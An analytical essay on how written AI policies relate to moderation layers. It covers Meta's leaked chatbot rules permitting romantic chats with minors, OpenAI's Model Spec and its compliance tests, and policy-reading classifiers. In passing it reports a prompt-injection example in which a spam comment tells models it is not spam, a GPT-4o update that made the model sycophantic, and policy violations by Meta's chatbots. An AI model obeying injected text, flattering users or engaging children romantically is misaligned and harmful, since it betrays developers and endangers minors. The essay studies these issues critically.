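The worker and the classifier agree on every reply, so Cohen's kappa between them is 1. Someone who judged the same 1,000 replies by the public policy alone would agree with them on 970, or 97%, for a kappa of about 0.75. But all 30 disagreements concern romantic conversations with children, which the worker and the classifier both miss.

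High agreement between layers shows that they apply the same standard, but not that the standard matches the company's stated values. Meta could have tested for that match by removing the labels from a sample of entries and having people who had read only its public policies judge the entries. They would probably have rejected the romantic examples at once.

Meta's models may not have followed the company's rules very closely either. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist who testified for New Mexico in a lawsuit against Meta, cited internal tests in which the chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That is the worst result, and the tests may have used prompts designed to provoke violations, so it is not an estimate of how often ordinary conversations broke the rules. But it suggests that Meta's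 models broke the company's rules, in addition to some of those rules being too loose. Better training could have made the models follow the rules, but it would not have tightened the rules themselves.

### Why the approvals did not stop it

Three departments approved the document, and they probably didn't all overlook the passages by chance. More likely, they were checking for different things, or someone noticed the passages and accepted them. Lawyers may have checked whether the answers were legal, and engineers whether contractors could apply the labels, without anyone comparing the document with Meta's public policies.

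The passages may have described a minimum standard. The document included a caveat that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and Horwitz told Hendrix that the lines marked where Meta would leave the model alone, even if an answer was a little unfortunate. This helps to explain the entry about crystals. It also suggests how a sensible person could have approved the document, if they took "acceptable" to mean "not bad enough to retrain the model". But a minimum standard should ban romance with children, so the caveat doesn't explain why the romantic answers passed.

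*Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* reports that Meta blamed the passages on incorrect notes and annotations that someone had added to the document. Meta also said that its senior policy staff had never meant to authorize such conversations. The passages did contradict the policy Meta described to Reuters. The example of an eight-year-old also makes little sense as a deliberate product decision, because Meta's chatbots were available only to users aged 13 and over.

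However, a stray annotation would not normally come with a general rule, several examples and a reason. The separate limit for children under 13 suggests someone had thought about where to draw the line. Jackson (2025), in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, described a whole section on users who say they are children. In a letter published on his Senate website, Senator Edward Markey objected that examples involving children appeared repeatedly and that Meta revised them only after Reuters made them public. The document's version history would show who added the passages and when, which would probably settle whether they were stray annotations.

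The third explanation is commercial pressure. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the guidelines reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two of them said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

Internal messages that New Mexico filed in court in January 2026 support this account. *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (Aaj News, 2026) covers them, although its headline claim is the state's allegation, not a court's finding. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the chatbots off, and that the AI team's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Other messages from that month mentioned work on romantic chatbots for users under 18. Nick Clegg, then Meta's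 head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted the products to be known for that.

New Mexico chose the messages, Zuckerberg wrote none of them, and Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. Some of them also count in his favour. One employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using characters under 18 for romance. The messages are about product decisions and do not show who wrote or approved the passages in the guidelines.

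Still, the messages make it hard to believe that romance with teenagers entered the guidelines only by mistake, when staff were building a product for it. Commercial pressure probably explains the general permission, and the idea of a minimum standard may explain why people approved it. The example of the eight-year-old is the part most plausibly included in error. The messages also show that some safety staff objected to parts of the plan. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create underage romantic characters for adults. Such objections can change a document only if the people who make them have the authority to stop it, and on parental controls, at least, these staff did not.

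### Inquiries and new rules

Within days of the report, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask who had approved the policies and how long they had been in effect (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). He requested every draft and final version of the guidelines, a list of the products they governed, and the enforcement playbooks, classifier specifications, refusal policies and evaluator guidelines. With those documents, an investigator could trace the permission from the guidelines to each layer of the moderation system and find any layer that still used the old text after Meta had deleted it.

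In late August 2025 Meta began training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm, according to The Decoder (2025). By the end of September its contractors had new guidelines, which Business Insider obtained. According to TechBriefly (2025), these banned romantic role play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one, as well as giving minors advice about intimacy. In January 2026 Meta said it had removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version.

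Removing teenagers' access is blunter than improving the guidelines but more dependable, because nobody has to judge whether a particular reply is romantic. It still requires Meta to know which users are teenagers. The new guidelines, like the old ones, became public through a leak. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, argued that such documents are among the best available guides to how these systems can be expected to behave, and wanted AI companies to be more open about them. Without the guidelines, an outsider who saw a chatbot flirt with a child could not have known whether Meta's rules allowed it.

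### The New Mexico ruling

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, filed in 2023, concerned much more than chatbots. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. The verdict concerned what Meta had told users, or failed to tell them, about the risks of its platforms, not the chatbot guidelines. In August a judge ruled that the platforms had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, according to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026).

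The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) includes the judge's order on chatbots. Meta had argued at length that teenagers work to get around its age checks, yet expressed surprise that people did not use its chatbots as intended. The judge found such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". The leaked guidelines also suggest that misuse was foreseeable, since they contain sample conversations with children and specify how the chatbot could reply.

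Under the order, Meta must "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualized interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. It must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. Rewriting the guidelines could satisfy "prohibit", but "prevent" requires the models and any filters around them to work. If Meta believes a user is under 18 but cannot estimate a precise age, it must treat them as a minor until they verify their age. The obligations last five years, and Meta must file a progress report with the court every six months.

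The order has a gap because its measures exclude WhatsApp, even though Meta's guidelines had covered its chatbots there too. The judge left WhatsApp out because it does not recommend strangers or content to teenagers. That is a sensible reason to exempt it from rules about predators who find children through recommendations, but it has little bearing on a chatbot that writes the romantic messages itself.

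Later in August, 51 other attorneys general announced a proposed $17 billion settlement, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). It would limit teenagers' time on Facebook and Instagram and pay for an independent auditor for five years. But New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that the settlement lacked his state's direct ban on romantic chatbot conversations with minors. He was already drafting a state law on chatbots. Two months after the settlement, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

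## OpenAI's Model Spec and the rules around it

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave, and has given up the copyright, so anyone can copy, test or criticize the text. By contrast, outsiders learned what Meta allowed its chatbots to tell children only because someone leaked the guidelines. OpenAI released the first version of the Model Spec in May 2024 and the eighth on October 29, 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the two latest versions.

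The Spec covers the models behind ChatGPT and the API, but not the filters and monitors around them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a March post on how the company writes the document, says that it "describes the model, not the entire product". The product also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. OpenAI sets out its rules for users and its enforcement methods on two other pages, and the three texts are not always consistent with one another.

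### Five levels of authority

In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gave each instruction to the model one of five levels of authority. The 2026 edition keeps them.

| Level | What can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation | Never write sexual content involving minors |
| System | Root rules, or a message from OpenAI | No erotica, except where the context makes it appropriate |
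| Developer | Root and System rules | A shop tells its chatbot not to offer free shipping |
| User | An explicit request from a user or developer | Don't insult people, unless someone asks for a roast |
| Guideline | Hints in the context | Don't swear, unless asked to talk like a pirate |

The model should first collect every instruction that might apply, from the Spec and the conversation. It should then drop any that conflict with higher-level instructions, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. Quoted text, attached files and web pages have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. In one example, a developer uses the model to detect spam in blog comments. A comment promoting a cryptocurrency includes a note to language models that it is definitely not spam, and the model should still classify it as spam.

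Until September 2025 the top two levels had the same authority, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI separated them to make clear which rules no conversation can change. It can vary the System rules by product or by the user's age, but it could not safely vary a rule against helping to build a biological weapon.

OpenAI calls the rules at these two levels hard rules. Most other rules are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something different. The Spec also contains lists of considerations and worked examples with good and bad answers. In one example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should calculate it, because this is school geometry and the user has shown no wish to build anything. If another user asks for the same volume in order to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse. A filter that searched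 for the word "bomb" would treat the two requests alike.

### A text that many departments approve

OpenAI also describes the Spec as "a coordination tool inside OpenAI". It gives staff in research, product, safety, policy, legal and other teams a shared vocabulary and a way to propose changes. Anyone in the company can comment, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI reports that these teams often reach consensus once they write down a tradeoff precisely.

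This should prevent some contradictions caused by departments using the same words differently. But people who approve a text agree only on its wording, and their own word lists and thresholds stay the same until somebody changes them. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff approved its chatbot guidelines too. OpenAI has published tests that compare its models with the Spec, but no similar tests of its filters.

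OpenAI's internal policies may also shape the Spec. The company says much of the Spec summarizes work its teams have already done on behavior, safety and policy. If engineers build the classifiers from the same internal policies, the classifiers can match the Spec even if those engineers never read it. Mismatches are more likely when a change starts in the Spec, perhaps because of public feedback, and the teams that maintain the other layers then have to adopt it.

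### Five values

The August 2026 edition had sections with titles such as "Stay in bounds" and "Use appropriate style". In October OpenAI rearranged the document around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes:

| Value | What it asks of the model |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what people want to achieve and help them do it |
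| Harm minimization | Respect firm safety limits and consider foreseeable consequences |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act |
| Care | Consider everyone the work affects, follow social and professional norms, and do reliable work |

The levels of authority are now part of the first value, and the principles for users aged 13 to 17 are part of the second. OpenAI added a Root rule that the model must support human oversight, including correction and shutdown, even when it is confident that the people in charge are wrong. OpenAI also lowered the rule about controlling side effects from Root to User level and removed most of the detailed style guidance, such as instructions to be warm or use a particular text format.

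OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". That is a sensible reason to explain a rule's purpose to a model, but it applies much less to the layers around the model, most of which cannot use an explanation.

### The rules for users and for enforcement

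OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit using the company's services for activities ranging from harassment and fraud to weapons development and political campaigning. The *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarizes the latest changes, which mainly concern training rival models on OpenAI's outputs, protecting minors, high-stakes decisions, national security work and platforms that resell access to OpenAI's models.

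Two items on the list could discourage people from finding faults in moderation. One is "circumventing our safeguards". A user might reasonably wonder whether that includes rewording a harmless request after a mistaken block. The other is "unsolicited safety testing", which could cover tests like the one in which reporters posed as teenagers and obtained erotica.

OpenAI describes enforcement on a separate page, *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). It looks for violations of its "terms or policies" with "classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists, and other automated systems", and staff may review what these flag. Possible penalties include warnings, limits on sharing and the loss of an account. OpenAI refers readers of the Spec to its usage policies, but neither those policies nor the enforcement page mentions the Spec.

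The Model Spec allows OpenAI's other safeguards to treat a request differently than the model does. If a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods, the model should describe them without detailed instructions. If the person then uses the answer to steal, OpenAI considers this misuse and may act against the account. The model should also translate or classify offensive text that a user supplies, which matters to anyone who uses it to moderate content. But OpenAI says it may block specific requests or monitor for unusual activity, and that these measures are "beyond the scope of the Model Spec".

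OpenAI's reason is that the model often lacks the context to judge misuse. This is convincing for account enforcement, because a single translation request looks ordinary, while hundreds from one account may not. It is less convincing for a blocklist, which usually has even less context than the model.

### Sexual fiction under three texts

The table compares how the October 2025 Spec and the current usage policies apply when several people ask ChatGPT for fiction with sexual content. The Spec here includes the principles for teenagers that OpenAI added in December 2025.

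| Request | Model Spec | Usage policies | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult wants a steamy story without explicit detail | Write it | Silent | No conflict |
| An adult wants an explicit story | Write a version without explicit detail | Silent | Only the Spec restricts it |
| A novelist wants a scene of sexual assault | Allow it if the artistic context makes it appropriate | Ban use for "sexual violence", with no mention of fiction | Possible conflict |
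| An adult wants a translation of an explicit chapter they wrote | Translate it without adding new material | Silent | No conflict |
| A 15-year-old wants sexual roleplay | Refuse | Forbidden | Agree |
| Anyone wants a sexual story about a school pupil | Refuse | Forbidden | Agree |

The usage policies and the Model Spec agree where the potential harm is greatest. On explicit stories, they don't strictly contradict each other, because the usage policies apply to the person and the Model Spec applies to the model. An adult who asks for an explicit story breaks no rule in the usage policies, but the model should still leave out the explicit detail. This can easily feel like a contradiction, as in a thread on OpenAI's community forum titled "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No."

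The Spec's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* quotes its statement that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". In the Spec, "prohibited" means that no context can justify the content, but a reader could take the statement as permission for everything else. Erotica is classed as "sensitive" content, which the model may write only in suitable contexts. Art is one of those contexts, and a short story is presumably art, yet the Spec's example rules out an explicit story about two people on a train. Two careful readers could therefore disagree about whether the model may write a love scene for a literary novel.

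The assault scene is the most serious problem. The usage policies may prohibit only promoting or committing sexual violence, or they may also prohibit depicting it. Under the broader reading, a reviewer could penalize a novelist for a conversation in which the model did what the Spec allows. Adding a phrase about fiction to the usage policies would resolve the ambiguity.

The enforcement page does not determine how any of the six requests should be handled. It mentions sexual content only to say that ChatGPT's search may omit websites with explicit material involving minors. If a classifier cut off an explicit story for an adult, the result would match the Spec, but the page describes looking for policy violations, and the policies do not ban the story. The adult may also be unable to appeal, because OpenAI accepts appeals against enforcement actions, and its examples of these do not include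 stopping a single answer.

The erotica rule is a System rule, so the developer of a romance-writing app cannot turn it off, but OpenAI can do so with a message to the model. OpenAI could have used such a message for the adult mode it shelved in March 2026, but the message would have changed only the model's instructions. A classifier or blocklist that OpenAI left unchanged might then have deleted scenes the model wrote.

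### Testing the models against the text

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Spec. It usually writes the Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Sometimes training produces the opposite of the behavior the Spec describes. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recounts how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Spec. OpenAI blamed how it had weighted feedback.

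*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measures the gap by dividing the Spec's text-only rules into 225 specific points and testing them with 596 short conversations. Each conversation has a rubric that briefly describes what counts as compliance. For example, if a developer sets up a bot that must answer only with a single haiku and a user asks it for three, the rubric accepts only a single haiku.

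GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, based on the Spec, the conversation and the rubric. A median score of 6 or 7 counted as compliance.

| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is large, although OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote some of the rules. With 596 prompts, chance alone could easily produce the two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own answers. The researchers checked the rubrics against human labels, but that might not reveal a grader's preference for its own answers.

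Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts describe simple, everyday situations, and the score gives a badly formatted poem the same weight as dangerous advice. The test is also of limited use for moderation because it covers only the model's answers. A model could score 100% even if a separate filter ended every chat that mentioned Brian Hood.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a minimum standard that they call three-way consistency: a company's model should follow the company's own text, according to that same model. For statement s in the specification, prompt x and model M, the score is the average of

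J(s, x, M(x))

where J is 1 if the judge decides that the answer M(x) follows the statement and 0 if not. The judge J is the same model as M. The researchers took 118 statements from three companies' documents, and GPT-4.1 generated 20 prompts for each, 2,360 in all. They tested 16 models from six developers, but could calculate this score only for the three companies with a suitable document.

Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. OpenAI's model therefore judged about a quarter of its own answers to be violations. The researchers chose prompts meant to produce both good and bad answers, so this share does not estimate how often the model breaks the rules in ordinary use. The ranking is also unreliable because each company faced different rules, and Google's rules came from a 2022 paper about Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, rather than from a specification for Gemini. Judges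 favouring their own company's model do not seem to have distorted the results much, since averaging the verdicts of three companies' models gave similar scores.

### Testing the text

A low score can also mean that a rule is badly worded. Under the Spec's rule on preventing imminent harm, the model should avoid advice that could injure someone if it were wrong, admit its lack of expertise and offer only generic suggestions. In SpecEval, several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, and the judges marked all of these responses as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose.

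The judges had a fairly good case. The October 2025 edition still contained this wording, along with an example about a gas leak. In that example, specific instructions, such as opening the windows and going to a neighbor's, are a violation, and the preferred answer suggests that the user "might consider leaving". A judge who had read it could reasonably reject detailed CPR instructions. If OpenAI trained a classifier on such verdicts, the classifier would learn to penalize potentially life-saving advice while agreeing perfectly with the text.

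Verdicts can quickly go out of date when a rule changes. The version of the Model Spec that Ahmed and colleagues used required most refusals to be about one sentence long, and Claude lost marks for longer ones. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced this rule with "safe completion", which favours more helpful and transparent answers near a safety limit. A grader still using the old rule would mark down some answers that OpenAI now wants.

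*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find weak passages on a larger scale. The researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios in which a model must put one value ahead of another and collected responses from twelve leading models. If a specification clearly settles a case, models trained to follow it should respond alike, so widespread disagreement suggests the text is unclear or contradicts itself.

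Responses in high-disagreement scenarios violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as responses in the other scenarios. The researchers traced the problems to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and rules too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one.

Disagreement between the models is only a clue that a specification needs rewording. The models came from different families, and their developers may want them to rank values differently, in which case no rewording would make them agree. The study also focused on the parts of specifications that concern a model's character, and the researchers suggest extending it to safety rules. Still, a company could use the same method on its moderation layers. It could send borderline posts to a classifier, a model and a reviewer, then have someone check whether the guidelines settle the posts on which they disagree.

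### Rules and judgment

In March 2026 OpenAI argued that even a highly intelligent model needs explicit rules, not just an instruction to "be helpful and safe". It said that intelligence can replace rules in mathematics, where there is a right answer, but that people disagree about values. "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make", the company wrote. With only that instruction, the model would decide what to refuse, and the public would have no text to dispute. Written rules also make behavior more predictable, and the company has to edit the text to change them.

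OpenAI admitted that some rules merely compensate for weak models. For example, it once told models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do this without the instruction. It also expected trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on skills that rules cannot fully capture, such as communicating doubt and avoiding unpleasant surprises.

The October revision moves only a little further in that direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. He argues that the five values are still written as rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue. He also objects that the revision removes instructions to love humanity and be curious, which he doesn't consider stylistic.

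Mowshowitz had already criticized the rule-based approach in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, writing that relying purely on rules "seems doomed as capabilities advance sufficiently" and worrying about conflicts between rules at the same level. Under the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, the model was to do nothing when rules at the highest level conflicted. That is safe if the conflict is about whether to delete someone's files, but it may be a bad choice if a user needs private information to prevent an injury.

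His main new criticism is that many of the worked examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer, so they give little guidance in difficult cases. This is a serious fault by OpenAI's own standard, because it wrote in March that its examples usually involve "a hard prompt near an important decision boundary".

One of the new examples seems to fit the criticism. A user who asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. Ordering it at once ignores the earlier request, and refusing outright gives that request too much weight. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. Few people would argue with that, since both alternatives are clearly worse. A harder case would be a user who calls it a deliberate exception for the fifth night in a row.

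The tests give some support to both sides. In the CPR verdicts, a capable judge applied a precise rule too literally. In the stress tests, models diverged when principles conflicted and the text didn't settle the conflict. The second problem is probably worse for a company that wants its layers to agree, because someone can find and rewrite a badly worded sentence, but it is much less clear what to change when two careful systems reach opposite verdicts.

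*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has invited the public to say where they disagree with the balance in the new version of the Model Spec. People can respond to a value, but objecting to a particular answer in a hard case will be easier. Easy examples therefore weaken the public debate that OpenAI gives as a reason for having a Spec.

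### What a filter can take from a value

A keyword filter or matching bank can't apply a value such as "care" directly, because it can only search for specific strings or files. Values influence a conventional classifier only through the people who label its training examples. If one labeller puts human agency first and another puts preventing harm first, the classifier will learn from conflicting labels.

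Hard rules are easier to translate into labels. A ban on sexual content involving minors gives labellers a fairly clear category, and OpenAI has kept its hard limits. Most of what it retired in October concerned style, which safety filters do not normally enforce, so the revision has probably done little harm to these moderation layers so far. The harm would be greater if OpenAI responded to a new kind of misuse with a value and an easy example where it would once have written a rule.

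Reasoning models, which are also on OpenAI's list of enforcement methods, can read a written policy and apply it, but a general policy may not be enough even for them. Guo and Wolfe note that their grader was more accurate when it had a short rubric for each case as well as the Spec, although the Spec alone should in theory be sufficient. A moderation system that had to apply five values without such rubrics would probably be less consistent than their grader.

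People who maintain a filter can still use the Spec to question what the filter blocks. Under the October 2025 edition, the model should protect private information but provide generally public facts about public figures. Refusing to give the office phone number of Toronto's mayor counts as a violation. Anyone comparing a list of blocked names with that example would need a good reason to keep an Australian mayor on the list.

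OpenAI could make this comparison routine with material it already has. Guo and Wolfe checked their rubrics against sample answers that people had labelled as compliant or non-compliant. OpenAI could run the compliant answers through its classifiers and blocklists and record every one they block. If there were one compliant answer for each of the 596 prompts, a filter that blocked 1% of them would produce about six cases to examine. Some blocks would be intentional, like those of OpenAI's biology monitor. For each of the others, OpenAI would have to correct either the filter or the Spec.

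## One written policy for classifiers and reviewers

Comparing a filter's blocks with the Model Spec can reveal a mismatch, but someone still has to correct the filter. A more ambitious proposal would replace separately trained filters with models that read the written policy each time they judge a post. Reviewers would use the same text, so one edit would affect every layer of moderation. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a detailed policy makes judges agree more often, though sometimes because the rule's meaning has changed. They also suggest that an edit doesn't affect every layer.

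### Labels or text

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the policy from labelled examples, so adding a rule requires new labels and retraining.

Gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of models that anyone can download. A developer supplies a policy and the content to judge, and the model reasons about both before it gives a verdict. A games forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and revise it the same afternoon without collecting new labels. OpenAI has since published ready-made teen safety policies for developers to use with the models, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

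OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. Updating Safety Reasoner's policy is faster than retraining a classifier.

But keyword filters and matching banks can't take a written policy as input, and Safety Reasoner reviews only some content. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select the relevant content, and only that goes to Safety Reasoner. Suppose OpenAI widened a policy to cover a kind of message that the small classifier did not detect. Those messages would never reach Safety Reasoner, so the edit would not take full effect until someone also retrained the small classifier.

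### Training a model on contradictory policies

A model that has learned a general idea of hate speech may apply it regardless of the policy it is given. To prevent this, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, CoPE, on policies that contradict each other. One policy might ban even subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. The same post then appears in the training data with opposite labels, so the model can predict the label only by reading the policy.

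This works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To find unclear wording, the researchers had a language model reword a policy without changing its meaning. They then had software label the same posts under both versions, and examined those whose labels differed. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are violations, with recall, the share of violations that get flagged.

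| Test | CoPE's F1 | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, researchers' own test | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Sexual content, researchers' own test | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Harassment, researchers' own test | 0.73 | 0.30 |

These are good results for a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. However, GPT-4o was already an old model by then, and CoPE beat it only on tests that the researchers labelled the same way as CoPE's training data. The two models tied on the outside dataset.

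Chakrabarti and colleagues justify such literal reading by describing how platforms already work. Policy staff can consider a rule's purpose, but they only have time to do this for a tiny fraction of posts. Software and front-line reviewers decide the rest, and the reviewers are "largely not allowed to use discretion". Companies therefore write front-line policies as black-and-white codes. This is probably an accurate account of what companies permit, but reviewers still have plenty of discretion in Davis's sense, which includes any choice open to an official in practice.

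The method also leaves out some of the hardest rules, because the researchers avoided criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. That would exclude many rules against trolling, which Reddit's moderators also disagreed about.

### A written list that produces the labels

Anthropic's safety classifiers fall between the two approaches. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company writes a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, uses it to produce labelled examples, and trains the classifier on them. Describing what is permitted helps the classifier learn the limits of what it should block. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

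The list is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave, so editing one does not change the other. As with the biology classifier, an edit to the list takes effect only after retraining.

### One clause in three versions

Suppose a local discussion site wants to protect people's privacy and writes its rule in three degrees of detail:

- **Short:** "Do not share private information."
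- **Medium:** "Do not share another person's home address, phone number or medical details without permission."
- **Long:** "Do not share another person's phone number or medical details, or reveal where they live by address or description, without permission. It does not matter if the information is available elsewhere. You may repeat contact details that people have published for a purpose, if you do so for that purpose. You may share details that help to find a missing person."

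| Post | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My landlord, Sam Carter, lives at 40 Hill Street. It's in the land registry." | Unclear | Remove | Remove |
| "Tom Reed, 71, is missing. He has dementia, so approach him gently." | Unclear | Remove | Keep |
| "The mayor lives in the blue house opposite the station." | Unclear | Keep | Remove |
| "Seen Ann's lost dog? The number on her poster is 555 0142." | Unclear | Unclear | Keep |

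The short version leaves readers to decide what counts as private. The medium version gives a clear answer for three of the four posts, but under it an appeal for a missing man comes down and directions to the mayor's house stay up. Two careful reviewers would agree on both decisions, even though the people who run the site would want neither.

The long version gives the results the site wants for these posts. But it also forbids mentioning that the US president lives in the White House, so someone will have to add another exception.

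### Whether longer definitions raise agreement

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security software, tried this on a larger scale. The harassment category was at first defined separately in a short public description, a workbook of rulings for human labellers, and a prompt inside the software. These documents contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticizing a public figure's work counts as harassment. The researchers settled these points and merged the three documents into one text of over 300 lines. The prompts, labelling guidelines, customer documentation and tests now all come from that text.

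The new text also includes two questions about each conversation: whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and whether harmful material appeared. If a user asks for a defamatory message and the chatbot refuses, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. A developer who received both answers could avoid the problem of the flagged refusal.

The researchers tested the longer definitions by having six models label real ChatGPT conversations twice, once using a definition of about a paragraph and once using the full document. They used 1,200 conversations for each of three categories and weighted the results to represent ordinary traffic. The table shows how often, per 1,000 conversations, four of the models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether a user intended harassment.

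| Model | Paragraph | Full document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

GPT-5.4 Mini had the largest reduction in disagreement in the study, at 57-fold. But some of the improvement probably comes from a narrower rule. The full document excludes fiction with no real target and hostility towards an AI, for example, so fewer conversations qualify as harassment. Suppose two judges each flag 30 conversations in 1,000, with 15 in common, so they disagree on 30. If a narrower rule leads each to flag only 2, with 1 in common, they disagree on 2. Disagreement has fallen 15-fold, but Cohen's kappa is about 0.5 in both cases. Berlin and Swanda did not report kappa, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction reflects a better shared understanding.

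They also had three people and three models read the same full document and judge 392 conversations from a safety benchmark. On non-violent crime, the people disagreed among themselves on 30.1% of conversations and the models on 8.4%. The gap was much smaller for hate speech (2.3% and 1.4%) and harassment (4.3% and 3.8%).

The human labellers made two recurring mistakes. They tended to file a conversation under the single best category even though several could apply. They also flagged death threats with no identifiable target, without working through the document's criteria. They were using the kind of discretion that companies say reviewers don't have. Asking them about one category at a time might have prevented many of the filing mistakes, so the comparison partly reflects how Cisco organized the work.

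Even with the full document, the three strongest models produced 191 disagreements. The researchers checked a random sample and found that most were ambiguous. The models cited real but different provisions. For example, a rule about slurs might support one verdict and an exception for education another. A person could settle such a case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, and the document did not specify that clearly enough.

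### Two readings of Bluesky's policy

A platform's own rules are a harder test because they weren't written for an experiment. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, in four equal groups: random posts, posts from verified organizations, posts that Bluesky had moderated, and posts that closely resembled these but that Bluesky had not moderated. Two of the researchers labelled each post using Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

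The models received anything from a list of labels to a full policy with 177 rules. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. As in Cisco's experiment, the detail seems mainly to have taught the models which posts not to flag. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Only about 27 of the random posts broke the rules, so changing a few verdicts could noticeably change these scores.

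The researchers measured agreement between models with Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement, p<sub>e</sub>, differently. If there are C possible labels and π<sub>k</sub> is the average share of items to which the two judges give label k, then

p<sub>e</sub> = Σ π<sub>k</sub>(1 − π<sub>k</sub>) / (C − 1)

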